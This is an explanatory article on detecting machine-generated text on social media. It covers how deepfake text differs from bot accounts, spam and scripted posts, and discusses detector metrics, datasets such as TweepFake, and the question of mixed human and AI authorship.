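# Detecting machine-generated text on social media: how deepfake text differs from spam, bots and scripted posts

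## Posts, accounts and campaigns as objects of detection

Machine-generated text is text whose wording a program composed, regardless of who posted it. Programs have held written conversations since the ELIZA chatbot of 1966, but recent language models have made such text easy to produce and hard to tell from a person's writing. Machine-generated text that could pass as human is often called deepfake text. The amount of it on social media is growing, and detection means working out which posts are machine-generated, usually without help from whoever published them.

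People use the word "bot" when asking about a post, an account or a campaign, but these are separate questions that require different evidence. A reader may want to know whether a program wrote a particular post. A platform's moderators may care more about whether software runs the account that published it, and an election researcher may ask whether that account and forty others are coordinating.

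### Evidence about posts, accounts and groups

Detecting a machine-generated post means judging its wording. Mahdipour Saravani, Ray and Ray (2021), in *Automated Identification of Social Media Bots Using Deepfake Text Detection*, define the task as deciding from the text of one tweet alone whether a human user or a program wrote it.

An account provides far more evidence than a single post. Software carries out all or most of a bot account's actions, and it leaves traces in the profile, the timing of posts and the account's contacts. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of Botometer, a public tool for scoring Twitter accounts. Its early versions computed more than 1,000 features of each account from its profile, posts, activity rhythm and social network. Only some of those features depend on wording, and a detector can work without them. Katyal (2026),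 in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, built one that uses features such as the account's age, the ratio of accounts it follows to its followers, and the share of digits in its handle.

Investigators can find evidence of a campaign only by comparing accounts with one another. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that authentic users act more or less independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as a sign of coordination. They pick a trace that accounts might share, such as images, a sequence of hashtags or the timing of activity. They then link every pair of accounts that share it, discard the weak links and examine the clusters that remain. In March 2017, for example, 23 Twitter accounts took the same handle within five days, though each change would have looked unremarkable on its own.

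Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Software can publish sentences that people wrote, and *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) reports that detectors that examine accounts one at a time do poorly on such bots when they are coordinated. A person can also paste a model's output into an account that no software controls. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) applied a statistical text detector to 51 Reddit communities over more than two years and found that generated text often came from a small fraction of users. Because the detector examined wording, this finding does not show whether those users were programs or people using a chatbot.

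Accounts can also coordinate without being automated. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, took the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most during the campaign and measured how similar their retweets were, giving more weight to obscure tweets than to popular ones. Some of the most tightly coordinated clusters were activists, including women born in the 1950s who were campaigning over the state pension age. The degree of coordination was almost completely uncorrelated with Botometer's bot scores, although one group, which opposed a tax measure known as the loan charge, had higher bot scores throughout. The result covers only one election and is subject to any errors in Botometer's scores. A text detector might contribute little in such a case, since a plain retweet contains no new wording to judge.

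Deception is also distinct from automation. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, found that researchers most often use a bot score as a stand-in for inauthenticity. It explains that this causes errors in both directions, because some bots are openly labelled as bots and do useful work, while a paid troll can deceive people without automating anything.

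### Language models, classifiers and labels

Most of the generated text now at issue comes from language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the tokens so far. A token is often a word, but it can also be part of a word, such as the "ed" in "educated", or an emoji. After "see you", a model might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.3 and "soon" 0.2. To write, it selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A model is trained for this prediction task on existing text, as Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) explain in *Machine Generated Text*.

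A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one instruction can yield a hundred differently worded posts. This matters for studying campaigns, where copied wording used to reveal the participants. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulated testbed of Telegram discussions, points out that every message in a campaign can now be a distinct paraphrase or translation at no extra cost.

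A detector is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. It gives each item a score, and a cut-off chosen by its operator turns the score into a decision. Developers commonly build a classifier from examples with known answers, called labels. An account-level label marks a whole account as "bot" or "human", and researchers often apply it to every post the account made. A post-level label records how a single post was produced. Developers adjust the classifier on some of the labelled examples, the training data, and measure its performance on others they held back, the test data.

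If the same person's posts appear in both the training and test data, a classifier may score misleadingly well by picking up that person's habits. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits its data by user, so that no user appears in both sets. Its dataset pairs real Reddit and Telegram messages with imitations that language models wrote in the same user's style.

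Even a post-level label can rest on the assumption that a person wrote the message. The Reddit messages in that collection date from October 2018 or earlier, when few people could generate a convincing comment. But the Telegram histories run up to April 2025, so a message labeled human there could have come from a chatbot.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 posts, of which a program composed 20 and people wrote 80. It flags 24 of them as generated.

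| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated posts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human-written posts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 posts, 20 of them machine-generated, and flags 24, of which 16 are machine-generated. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are generated, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of generated posts that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written posts that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. People confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 8 of 24, or 33%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be lower on a platform where generated posts were rarer, because a larger share of the flagged posts would be human-written.

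Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 88%. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. A detector that never flagged anything would still classify 80 of these posts correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. In the example, these are 80% on generated posts and 90% on human-written ones, so balanced accuracy is 85%. The detector that never flags anything gets 50%.

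All these figures change when the operator moves the cut-off, but AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't, because it is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen generated post scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 20 generated and 80 human-written posts form 1,600 such pairs. An AUC of 0.9 would mean that the generated post scored higher in 1,440 of them, counting each tie as half. The operator couldn't tell from the AUC where to put the cut-off, or how many innocent users a given cut-off would flag.

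Botometer pools the votes of small classifiers called decision trees, and its original score was the fraction of them that classed an account as a bot. That fraction is not a probability, but Yang and colleagues found that users very commonly took a score of 80% to mean that four in five accounts with that score were automated. Later versions report a number from zero to five instead.

In Katyal's experiment on 2,432 Twitter accounts labelled by human reviewers, a classifier using only profile and account history reached a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.977. A classifier using only content reached an AUC of 0.830. Account evidence can evidently identify a bot without any analysis of its words, at least in this dataset, where 46% of the human accounts but only 1% of the bots had a verified badge. X now sells verification, so a badge is weaker evidence of a human account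 than it was. The experiment was also a weak test of text analysis, because the content classifier used counts of features such as links, hashtags and words in the account's biography and one sampled tweet, rather than analysing how the sentences read.

### Why posts are hard material

Researchers first developed many text detection methods on news articles, essays and reviews. Posts are shorter and more loosely written, and they contain a lot that is hardly language. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' data, the real messages averaged 156 characters and the generated ones 136, even though the researchers had excluded messages with fewer than ten characters of text. Some messages were so short, or so full of emoticons and symbols, that software could not identify their language.

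Short messages give a detector less evidence, and some are too short to score. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) had to exclude such posts from its check for generated content, and its detector did not reliably recognise generated comments. An estimate of the share of generated text on a platform may therefore cover only the longer posts.

Informality also makes machine-generated text harder to spot. Odd grammar and abrupt changes of subject might suggest that a program wrote a newspaper article, but people often write that way on Twitter. For example, the dataset that Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues used contains a tweet by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wishing for more stories about whales, and a tweet by a person musing about putting a tree indoors, as at the Cherry Hill mall.

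Links and mentions cause a different problem because a classifier can use them as a shortcut. In the Reddit and Telegram messages, links occurred at a rate of 4.2% in the real text and 0.6% in the generated text, and mentions of other users at 0.46% and 0.29%. A classifier trained on such data might treat a link as a sign of a human author. Katyal, however, simulated an attacker who removed surplus links from bot tweets to make them look human. Having few links can therefore suggest a generated reply, while having many can suggest a promotional bot, which is a reason to check what a detector has learned before trusting it on new material.

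### Why researchers turned from accounts to text

Detection has moved towards text, even though account evidence can work well. Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues gave two reasons in 2021: information about accounts was often unavailable, and cyborg accounts escaped detectors that relied on it.

A person and software run a cyborg account together. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, describes these accounts as either bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots, and argues that the labels "bot" and "human" cannot represent them. The human activity also makes them look ordinary. In an experiment Cresci reports, hundreds of experienced social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones only 24% of the time. Examining individual posts can in principle separate what a program composed from what the person typed, without classifying the whole account.

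The shortage of data has grown worse since 2021. Bot research depended on Twitter's API, the interface that lets outside programs request the platform's data. In February 2023 the company, now X, announced that it would start charging for access. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an assessment by a Brazilian research group, lists prices of $200 a month for up to 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month for up to a million, with a free tier limited to 100. Reddit also restricted its free access, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, concludes that work on X now has to rely on old datasets, and that without current ones nobody can reliably check how bot detectors perform there.

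European regulation may restore some of researchers' access to platform data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X, which the Commission fined in December 2025, has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data by January 2027. That access may still lack the most useful details. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared what TikTok sends to a user's browser with what its research interface supplies, and found that researchers could obtain 32 of 186 data fields. Across TikTok and Instagram, the missing fields included the platforms' own labels for AI-made content.

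A text detector needs much less, because it can assess a single public post before the post has spread or the account has built up a history. But its developers still need large collections of posts for training and testing, so the restrictions that led researchers to focus on text also limit how well they can test their detectors.

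## What counts as deepfake text

Deepfake text is commonly defined as human-like text that a program composed automatically, with or without a seed. A seed is the words or instructions a person gives a generator to start or steer its output. Users of language models usually call it a prompt.

### Where the definition comes from

The wording closely follows Harrag, Debbah and colleagues' *BERT Transformer model for Detecting Arabic GPT2 Auto-Generated Tweets* (2020), which applies the term to text that a program generates automatically, "with or without human seed input", and that "could fool a human" into believing another person wrote it. The sentence begins "We define", but the definition is in quotation marks, with a footnote to a *Wired* article about AI-generated text, so the wording may be the magazine's.

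Later in the paper they refer to "human-like texts that were automatically generated by machines with or without seed input". This version is slightly wider because it can include human-like text that doesn't fool anyone about its origin, such as a poem under the heading "written by a chatbot".

Harrag and colleagues needed a definition because they wanted to train a detector, and the closest existing dataset did not suit them. It held 3,503 Arabic tweets that annotators had marked as human or bot content. Much of the bot content was verses from the Quran, proverbs and sexual material. It did not fit the definition, because a bot that posts a verse copies text instead of composing it. The researchers kept the human tweets and added more from the same users' timelines to reach 4,196. They then generated 3,512 deepfake texts of 15 to 35 words by giving the human tweets as seeds to a small version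 of GPT-2 trained on Arabic Wikipedia.

They then tested classifiers on these texts. Their definition requires the texts to be human-like, but they assumed this and report no test of whether the texts fooled human readers. In the one example they print, a personal tweet about something seen after dawn leads into what reads like a news report of a shooting that killed four people and injured five. Somebody scrolling past might or might not take it for a person's post.

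### Rival definitions

*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2021) explains "deepfake" as a blend of "deep learning", the training of layered artificial neural networks, and "fake". It applies the word to AI-generated images, video, audio and text that are "potentially deceptive", and adds that deepfakes have good uses too. Like Harrag and colleagues' "could fool", this phrase concerns the effect a text might have on a reader, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The two definitions differ on technique, because Harrag and colleagues accept any automatic method while Fagni and colleagues tie the word to AI, and by its etymology to deep learning.

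Other definitions are broader. Crothers and colleagues, whose survey covers machine-generated text in general, include any natural language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". The text does not have to be human-like, and it can be something a person wrote and software altered. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection*, also count altered text, but only if the result is highly realistic. They divide text deepfakes into synthetic text and text from AI-powered bots. This division is awkward because the first category describes how the text was produced and the second describes what kind of account posts it, so a comment that GPT-4 writes and a bot posts belongs to both.

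In ordinary use, "deepfake" rarely refers to text. Merriam-Webster's *Words We're Watching* describes a deepfake as typically a video in which an algorithm has replaced one person with another. Academic usage is similar, and most definitions include deception. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to extract definitions from 826 peer-reviewed papers and checked conflicting results by hand. Of the 659 papers that contained a definition, 94.7% included deceptive uses and 16.7% included non-deceptive ones, so at least 75 papers included both. These figures are a weak guide to text because 95.3% of the same papers described deepfakes as transferring one identity onto another, as in a face swap.

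Even for video, some definitions of deepfakes don't depend on intent. *How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?* (2019) defines deepfake videos by the technique used to make them, and cites internet users who put Nicolas Cage's face on other film characters as a joke.

The phrase "deepfake tweets" can also mean tweets about deepfakes. Rupapara, Rustam and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake tweets classification using stacked Bi-LSTM and words embedding*, classify the sentiment of such tweets to learn what people think about deepfakes. Their accuracy figures do not show whether a classifier can recognise generated text. *A Review of Image Processing Techniques for Deepfakes* uses the word "deepfake" even more loosely, applying it to tweets because they "may also be fake". Under that definition, a false rumour typed by a person would count as a deepfake.

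### How a program composes a post

The second clause, that a program composed the text, is easiest to understand from a very simple generator. A Markov chain picks each token by looking only at the token before it. The program counts how often each token follows each other token in some example text, then turns the counts into probabilities. Suppose the examples are these three posts:

- my cat is asleep again
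- my train is late again
- my train is full

"My" occurs three times, and "train" follows it twice, so the probability of moving from "my" to "train" is 2/3. The same counting gives the other probabilities in the chain.

| Current token | Next token and its probability |
|---|---|
| (start) | my 1 |
| my | train 2/3, cat 1/3 |
| cat | is 1 |
| train | is 1 |
| is | asleep 1/3, late 1/3, full 1/3 |
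| asleep | again 1 |
| late | again 1 |
| full | (end) 1 |
| again | (end) 1 |

To write a post, the program begins at the start marker and moves to "my", the only option. It then picks at random between "train" and "cat". Suppose it picks "train", which has a probability of 2/3. The next word must be "is", and the program then picks from three equally likely words. If it picks "asleep", "again" must follow, and the finished post is "my train is asleep again". The probability of this exact post is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, since every other step was certain.

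None of the three examples contains that sentence. The chain can produce six different posts, three of them new, and over many runs 4 in 9 posts would be new. This counts as composition under the definition, because the program chose the wording and no person had written the sentence beforehand. A program that picked one of the three examples at random would only republish it.

The chain's weakness is that it uses too little of the preceding text. Its choice of the word after "is" doesn't depend on whether the post is about a cat or a train, so "asleep" is as likely to follow "the train is" as "the cat is".

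Later generators still produce text one token at a time, but they retain more of what came before. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, keeps a running summary of all the tokens so far and uses it to calculate the probabilities for the next one. With enough training text, it could learn that "asleep" seldom follows "train is". The summary loses earlier information as the text gets longer, so a variant called the LSTM (long short-term memory) learns which information to keep. Some RNNs generate text letter by letter instead of word by word.

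GPT-2 uses a mechanism called attention, which relates each token directly to earlier ones in the text, however far back they are. Its developers also trained it on a huge body of general text, which gives it a great advantage over the chain. Someone who wanted it to imitate a particular Twitter user would usually fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on that user's tweets.

The models of 2026 rarely need fine-tuning. They still produce text token by token, but their developers have trained them to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a complaint about a late train in the voice of a tired nurse and get a usable post. They can also revise a post that somebody else wrote, which a Markov chain cannot do. Such revision is the main reason the word "composed" is hard to apply.

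#### Starting from nothing and starting from a prompt

The chain above began from only a start token, which marks the beginning of a text. Language models can do the same, and Crothers and colleagues call this unconditional generation. The output then depends on the training data and on chance.

Generation from a seed is conditional. Fagni and colleagues explain that the model processes the seed's tokens before it selects any of its own. If the seed is "my cat", the Markov chain adds "is" and then chooses between "asleep", "late" and "full" with the same odds as before, because it no longer takes "cat" into account. In a language model, both words of the seed can influence everything that follows.

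The definition does not distinguish between two kinds of seed, opening words and instructions. Opening words may stay in the finished post, and a person then wrote part of it. An instruction may determine the post's subject, opinion and tone, but its words do not normally appear in the post. Under the phrase "with or without a seed", typing an instruction does not count as writing the text, but the phrase does not limit how much of a finished post can be the seed.

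### TweepFake's collection

Harrag and colleagues' generated texts never appeared on Twitter. Fagni and colleagues wanted machine-generated tweets that accounts had really posted, so they looked for people who said they had done this. They searched Twitter, the web and the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "GPT-2" and "RNN". They kept only accounts that referred to text generation in their Twitter description, a linked page or a related GitHub project, and from these chose accounts that imitated a particular human user.

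This left 23 bots imitating 17 human accounts. The references in Fagni and colleagues' preprint (2020) show that the targets included Elon Musk, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump, who had six imitators. The researchers downloaded the timelines and sampled them to get equal numbers of human and bot tweets. When one human account had 3,193 tweets and its imitator had 1,245, they drew 1,245 at random from the human account. The finished dataset has 25,572 tweets, half from the bots and half from the people they imitated.

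The dataset is balanced between human and bot tweets, but the bot tweets are spread unevenly across accounts. Five accounts supplied almost two thirds of the generated tweets, while one supplied only 11. GPT-2 accounts contributed 3,711 tweets, 29% of the generated half, and 1,792 of those came from a single account. The preprint links that account to a project that fine-tuned GPT-2 on the tweets of dril, a pseudonymous comedian. Nearly half of the GPT-2 examples a detector can learn from in this dataset therefore imitate one writer with a very odd style.

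Fagni and colleagues labeled tweets by account. If an account's description stated that a neural network wrote its tweets, they put every tweet sampled from it in the generated half. They relied on the maker's own statement and considered annotators' guesses unreliable. The label would be wrong for any tweet that the maker typed by hand, such as an announcement that the bot was down for repairs. The researchers could not find out which technology the makers of two accounts had used. Those accounts supplied 1,575 tweets, about 12% of the generated half.

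#### Markov chains in a deepfake dataset

One of the 23 bots, named Jaden Trudeau, was a pure Markov chain. It imitated two people at once and contributed 1,030 tweets. Two more accounts, with 2,235 tweets, described their method as an RNN combined with a Markov chain, but Fagni and colleagues could only guess how the combination worked.

Fagni and colleagues derive "deepfake" from "deep learning", and Merriam-Webster considers that derivation likely. A Markov chain is not deep learning because it has no neural network; the cat-and-train example needed only counting. On a strict reading, the term therefore excludes the 8% of generated tweets in TweepFake that came from Markov chains.

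Harrag and colleagues' definition avoids the difficulty because it does not mention any technique. It counts a tweet generated by a Markov chain as deepfake text only if the tweet could pass as human, and otherwise as merely generated text. This seems the better approach for social media, where readers see the post but cannot inspect the program that produced it. Technique still matters to anyone building a detector, since different generators leave different traces, and the detectors tested on TweepFake had more trouble with GPT-2 than with the older methods. It is therefore useful to record which generator produced each post, as TweepFake mostly does, but this does not justify making the generator part of the definition.

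### A parody account with a label

The account dril_gpt2 openly posted GPT-2 imitations of dril, and its followers knew they were reading machine-generated text. Its handle included the model's name, and a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, records its display name as "wint but Al", a play on dril's display name, "wint". A similar account, drilbot_neo, became widely popular, and its creator discussed it with Al-Sibai in *Welcome to "Robot Hell"!*

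A program composed the words, so the tweets satisfy that clause. People who ran accounts of this kind often picked the best tweets by hand from a much larger output, but they didn't compose them. Their selection does make the published tweets more human-like than the generator's average output. Whether the tweets satisfy the human-like clause depends on whether it covers the words alone or the words together with the account's name. Many of the tweets could pass for dril's on their own, but nobody who knows what GPT-2 is should be fooled after seeing the handle.

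Researchers disagree about whether the definition of deepfake text should require an intent to deceive. One argument for requiring it is that most researchers and most ordinary speakers associate deepfakes with deception, as Liu and colleagues found. Another is that calling a labelled joke a deepfake groups its author with fraudsters, and a platform that moderated posts based on that term might remove harmless comedy.

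However, intent is not a property of the text, since the same sentence could appear on dril_gpt2 and on an account that falsely claims to be dril. Posts can also lose their labels when they are copied. The Hugging Face page describes a further model that someone trained on 3,108 of dril_gpt2's tweets, and a screenshot of a tweet can leave out the account name. Requiring an intention to deceive would also leave TweepFake with hardly any deepfakes, because its makers selected accounts that disclosed what they were.

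The second argument is stronger for defining a kind of text. A detector of generated text has no access to intent. Intent does matter when a platform decides what to do about a post, and a moderator can consider it then, with evidence about the account and the label.

### Output that fools nobody

Early generators often produced nonsense, and recent ones sometimes produce text that is recognizably machine-written. Posts like these are generated text but not deepfake text, which must also be human-like. It is hard to decide when a post fails this requirement.

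A text can contain noticeable errors and still count as deepfake text. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports in an analysis of GPT-2 that readers noticed grammatical and factual mistakes in generated news stories but still judged the stories authentic. The effect of errors also depends on whom the program imitates. Dril's posts are full of deliberate mistakes in spelling and logic, so a garbled tweet that would look absurd from a newspaper could easily pass as his. The definitions also do not specify how many readers a text must fool, or how attentive they must be. Fagni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people identified generated text with about 54% accuracy, close to guessing, but they did not run such a test on the tweets in their own study and recommended that one be done.

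A fluent post can also fail to pass as human. In an article carried by ArcaMax in 2026, researchers describe how they found "fox8", a network of more than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams. They discovered it because some accounts had published ChatGPT's refusals, which were grammatically perfect but described their writer as an AI language model.

Here the operators certainly meant to deceive, so a definition based on intent would count the refusals as deepfakes. That has some merit, since the refusals are evidence of the same fraud as the network's more convincing posts. But a definition based on effect describes the refusals more accurately, because they deceived no careful reader. In practice, researchers seldom apply the test to individual posts. TweepFake includes everything its 23 bots published, sensible or not, which amounts to judging the generator and assuming that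 its posts are human-like enough.

### When a person and a model share the work

The remaining hard cases all depend on what "composed" means. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of text detection, doubts that there is a single boundary between human and AI text. One party may supply the ideas, another the structure and another the words, and somebody may then revise them. For his own essay, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and wrote portions of early drafts, and he then rewrote most of the sections, so neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well.

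Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, make the problem more precise by recording the origin of every token. A token can come from the person, from the AI or from both, as when a model corrects a word that a person typed. The AI share of a text is then

AI share = tokens from the AI ÷ all tokens,

and the text counts as AI-generated if the share reaches a threshold, written τ. Tokens of mixed origin do not add to the AI share. The threshold is a choice of policy, and Dycke and colleagues consider values from 0.1 to 0.5 typical.

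#### A human post that a model proofread

Suppose a person writes a post of 20 words and a model corrects the spelling of three. Those three words are of mixed origin and none of the 20 comes from the AI alone, so the AI share is zero and the post counts as human at any threshold above zero. It also counts as human under the definition of deepfake text, because the person composed the wording and the program only corrected it. It does not count as human under Crothers and colleagues' definition, because the machine modified the text, or under Hashmi and colleagues' definition if the result is realistic enough.

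The narrower definition is preferable because one that included every post in which a machine corrected a comma would cover a huge number of posts by people with nothing to hide. A proofread post can still be deceptive, such as a fake testimonial for a diet pill, but the false claim comes from the person who wrote it. Knowing who chose the words doesn't help the victim of a fraud, but that is a reason to pursue fraud directly instead of stretching the meaning of "generated" to cover it.

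"Proofreading" can also amount to rewriting. If the person asks the model to make the post punchier and it replaces 12 of the 20 words, the AI share is 60%, above every typical threshold.

#### A machine translation

If a person writes a post in Turkish and a program translates it into English, the translation meets all three clauses of the definition as long as it reads naturally. The program chose every English word, using the Turkish original as a very complete seed. Crothers and colleagues also list translation among the tasks of text generation.

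Many people will be uncomfortable with a definition that counts machine-translated posts as deepfake text. Crothers and colleagues cite a figure of more than a billion people who had used an online translation tool in the previous week. Few of them were trying to pass off a machine's thoughts as their own, and the opinion in a translated post is still its author's. One advantage of an intent test is that it would excuse these users. It would also catch an operator who writes one message and publishes it in ten languages through accounts that pose as locals. The current definition does not distinguish that operator from an immigrant writing to the neighbours.

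But the two translations could be identical word for word, so the text can't distinguish them either. It is more honest to count fluent machine translation as deepfake text, as the definition requires, and label it separately in any dataset where the difference matters, than to exclude it on grounds that nobody can check from the post.

#### A model's draft that a person rewrote

In the reverse case, the model writes first and the person edits. If the model drafts a 20-word post and the person replaces 12 of the words, the AI share is 0.4. The post is then AI-generated under a threshold of 0.3 but human under a threshold of 0.5. If the person replaces every word, the share falls to zero. The post then counts as human text even if it keeps the model's argument and order, because the clause about composition concerns wording.

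Someone might rewrite a machine-generated draft because they disagree with it or because they want to get past a detector. In the second case, the post could arguably count as a deepfake, since its author wanted to hide the machine's part in it. But if few of the machine's words remain, the author has hidden that part by doing the writing, and it is hard to see what the program composed.

Researchers have tried to represent mixed text by marking where the author changes. *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) builds three arrangements: a human opening that an AI continues, an AI opening that a human continues, and passages that alternate. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people located the change correctly in only 23.4% of cases. In real collaboration, the author may change more often than these arrangements suggest.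 Dycke and colleagues asked 99 people to write with and without models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and logged every edit. The 362 texts they kept averaged 459 words and changed author about 23 times, or roughly once every 20 words. These were essays and scientific pieces, and nobody has shown that people write posts the same way. If they do, an ordinary tweet might contain one change of author or none.

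The choice of definition also affects how good a detector appears to be. Dycke and colleagues moved the threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 and recalculated one detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The score changed by 0.07 on their own data and by as much as 0.8 on another dataset. They also tried a rule that allows a model to polish a person's sentences but not to contribute anything more. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, scored above 0.9 at recognising documents that were at least half AI-written, but only about 0.25 at finding sentences that broke the polishing rule. Applying that rule requires knowing what the writer asked the model to do, which is seldom clear from the finished sentence.

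Existing datasets often don't state the threshold for labeling a text "AI". Dycke and colleagues reconstructed the origins of the text in two widely used collections of AI-polished writing and found that some documents labeled "AI" contained no AI-written tokens.

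## How spam, bot accounts and scripted posts differ from deepfake text

"Deepfake text" describes a post's wording, "spam" its purpose, and "bot account" its operator. Spam is unwanted bulk or promotional posting. "Scripted post" also describes wording, but wording from a different source. Either someone wrote the text in advance, or a program assembled it by simple rules, such as filling in the blanks in a template.

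A post can be spam, follow a script and come from a bot account all at once, as when software publishes the same advertisement every hour. People therefore tend to use the terms interchangeably, which causes problems when a post fits only one of them.

### Four questions about a post

Four independent questions distinguish spam, bot accounts, scripted posts and deepfake text: who or what posts, where the words came from, what the post is for, and whether the operator discloses any automation of the posting or the writing. The table applies these questions to eleven cases.

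| Case | Who posts | Source of the words | Purpose | Automation disclosed? | Deepfake text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer app on a person's account | Software and a person | Existing prayers or scripture | Worship | Often | No |
| Weather feed | Software | Template filled with data | Information | Usually | No |
| Sexual-content bot | Software | Usually stock phrases | Sales or fraud | No | Usually not |
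| Job-offer spammer | Person or software | One prepared message | Advertising or fraud | No | No |
| Fake follower | Software | Few or no posts | Inflating an audience | No | No |
| Retweet bot | Software | Other users | Amplification | Sometimes | Only if the original was |
| Sockpuppet | Person with a false identity | That person | Deception | None to disclose | No |
| Templated comment to a regulator | Software, under a private person's name | Interchangeable phrases | Political influence | No | Borderline |
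| Labelled parody account | Software | Language model | Comedy | Yes | Yes, if human-like |
| Scam bot with a language model | Software | Language model | Fraud | No | Yes, if human-like |
| Person posting a chatbot's text | Person | Language model | Any | Seldom | Yes, if human-like |

"Bot account" is the least settled of these terms. *Exploring social bots* (Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions that differ on how automated an account must be and whether it must imitate a person. One covers any account that software controls, while others include accounts that it only partly controls. A stricter one requires a program that interacts with people, produces content automatically and aims to mimic and possibly change human behaviour.

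A weather feed is a bot under the broad definition but not under the strict one, since it doesn't impersonate anyone. A fake follower that never posts also falls outside the strict definition, although most people would call it a bot. Lopez-Joya and colleagues adopt a definition that covers both: an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts". It doesn't specify how much automation is enough or where the words come from, because "produce" can mean either compose or merely publish.

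In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019) scored 450 Arabic Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 for bot-like behaviour rather than dividing them sharply into bots and humans. Their checklist includes tweeting at the same minute of the day, liking one's own tweets and following nobody. A few items concern wording, but they describe text unlike deepfake text. One is posting random letters that form no words, which hardly resemble human writing. Another is posting a famous quotation, which is copied from an existing source, at about the same time as several other accounts.

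### Verses and prayers on a schedule

Much of an account's output can be automatic without a program composing any of it. Several services, for example, post Islamic prayers or verses from the Quran on a subscriber's own Twitter account. *Prayer-Bots and Religious Worship on Twitter* (Öhman, Gorwa and Floridi, 2019) describes one of them, Du3a.org. Within hours of a subscriber authorising it to use their account, it began posting a short supplication at regular intervals. Every post included the service's web address, and by searching for that address the researchers counted 3.8 million posts in 48 hours in June 2018.

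Öhman and colleagues also read a few dozen of the accounts closely. Some seemed to exist only for the prayers, but most belonged to ordinary users, whose photos and everyday remarks appeared between the automated posts. These are cyborg accounts. The researchers don't call them bots, a word they reserve for fake-identity accounts created purely to spread content.

The web address also revealed the automation to anyone who recognised it. Athantweets, a competing service, charged 100 Saudi riyals a year (about $27) for a premium version that hid its address. Its posts, which still used existing prayers, were then virtually indistinguishable from other tweets with Quranic content.

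In *Holy Tweets*, Abokhodair, Elmadany and Magdy (2020) came across automated verse posting while studying why people share the Quran. They collected 5.8 million Arabic tweets from 2016 and 2017 containing phrases that people usually put before or after a verse, such as "God says". A program split each tweet into sentences and compared every sentence of at least three words with the text of the Quran. This left 2.63 million tweets containing a verse or part of one.

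Many of these tweets had the same hashtag, meaning "prayer", which appeared so consistently that the researchers suspected bots. They examined the tweets' metadata, the information Twitter stores with each post, and found that apps had published them. The ten apps they identified had posted about 235,000 of the tweets from 24,000 accounts. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers counted posts from all other apps as manual. The figure also isn't comparable with Du3a's millions, because the search covered only tweets with a verse and one of the chosen phrases.

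The researchers found the scripture by matching text and identified the automated posts from metadata. They could not have detected the automation from the wording of a single post, because a verse reads the same whether a person types it or an app publishes it. As a group, though, the app posts were unusual. About 94% fell into one thematic category, because the apps kept repeating a single verse. Other users retweeted only 6% of the app posts, compared with 22% of the posts that the researchers took to be manual.

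For many subscribers, the posting is a form of worship. Abokhodair and colleagues connect it to "ceaseless charity", a good deed that keeps earning reward for the person who did it after they die. Some services promise to keep posting after a subscriber dies, and families also register accounts in memory of dead relatives. A subscriber's death can therefore turn a cyborg account into a pure bot account without changing the kind of text it publishes.

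Automated accounts post Christian scripture too. Christianity Today's *Scripture as Spam* (2016) reports an estimate by Stephen Smith of OpenBible.info that about 20 million of the 40 million Bible verses shared on Twitter in a year came from accounts that posted nothing else. At the time, Russell Wilson, an American football player, was posting a verse every day under his own name. Smith called the verse-only accounts spam, but one expert the magazine consulted did not care how, or how often, scripture reached the internet. Whether bulk posting is unwanted depends partly on who receives it.

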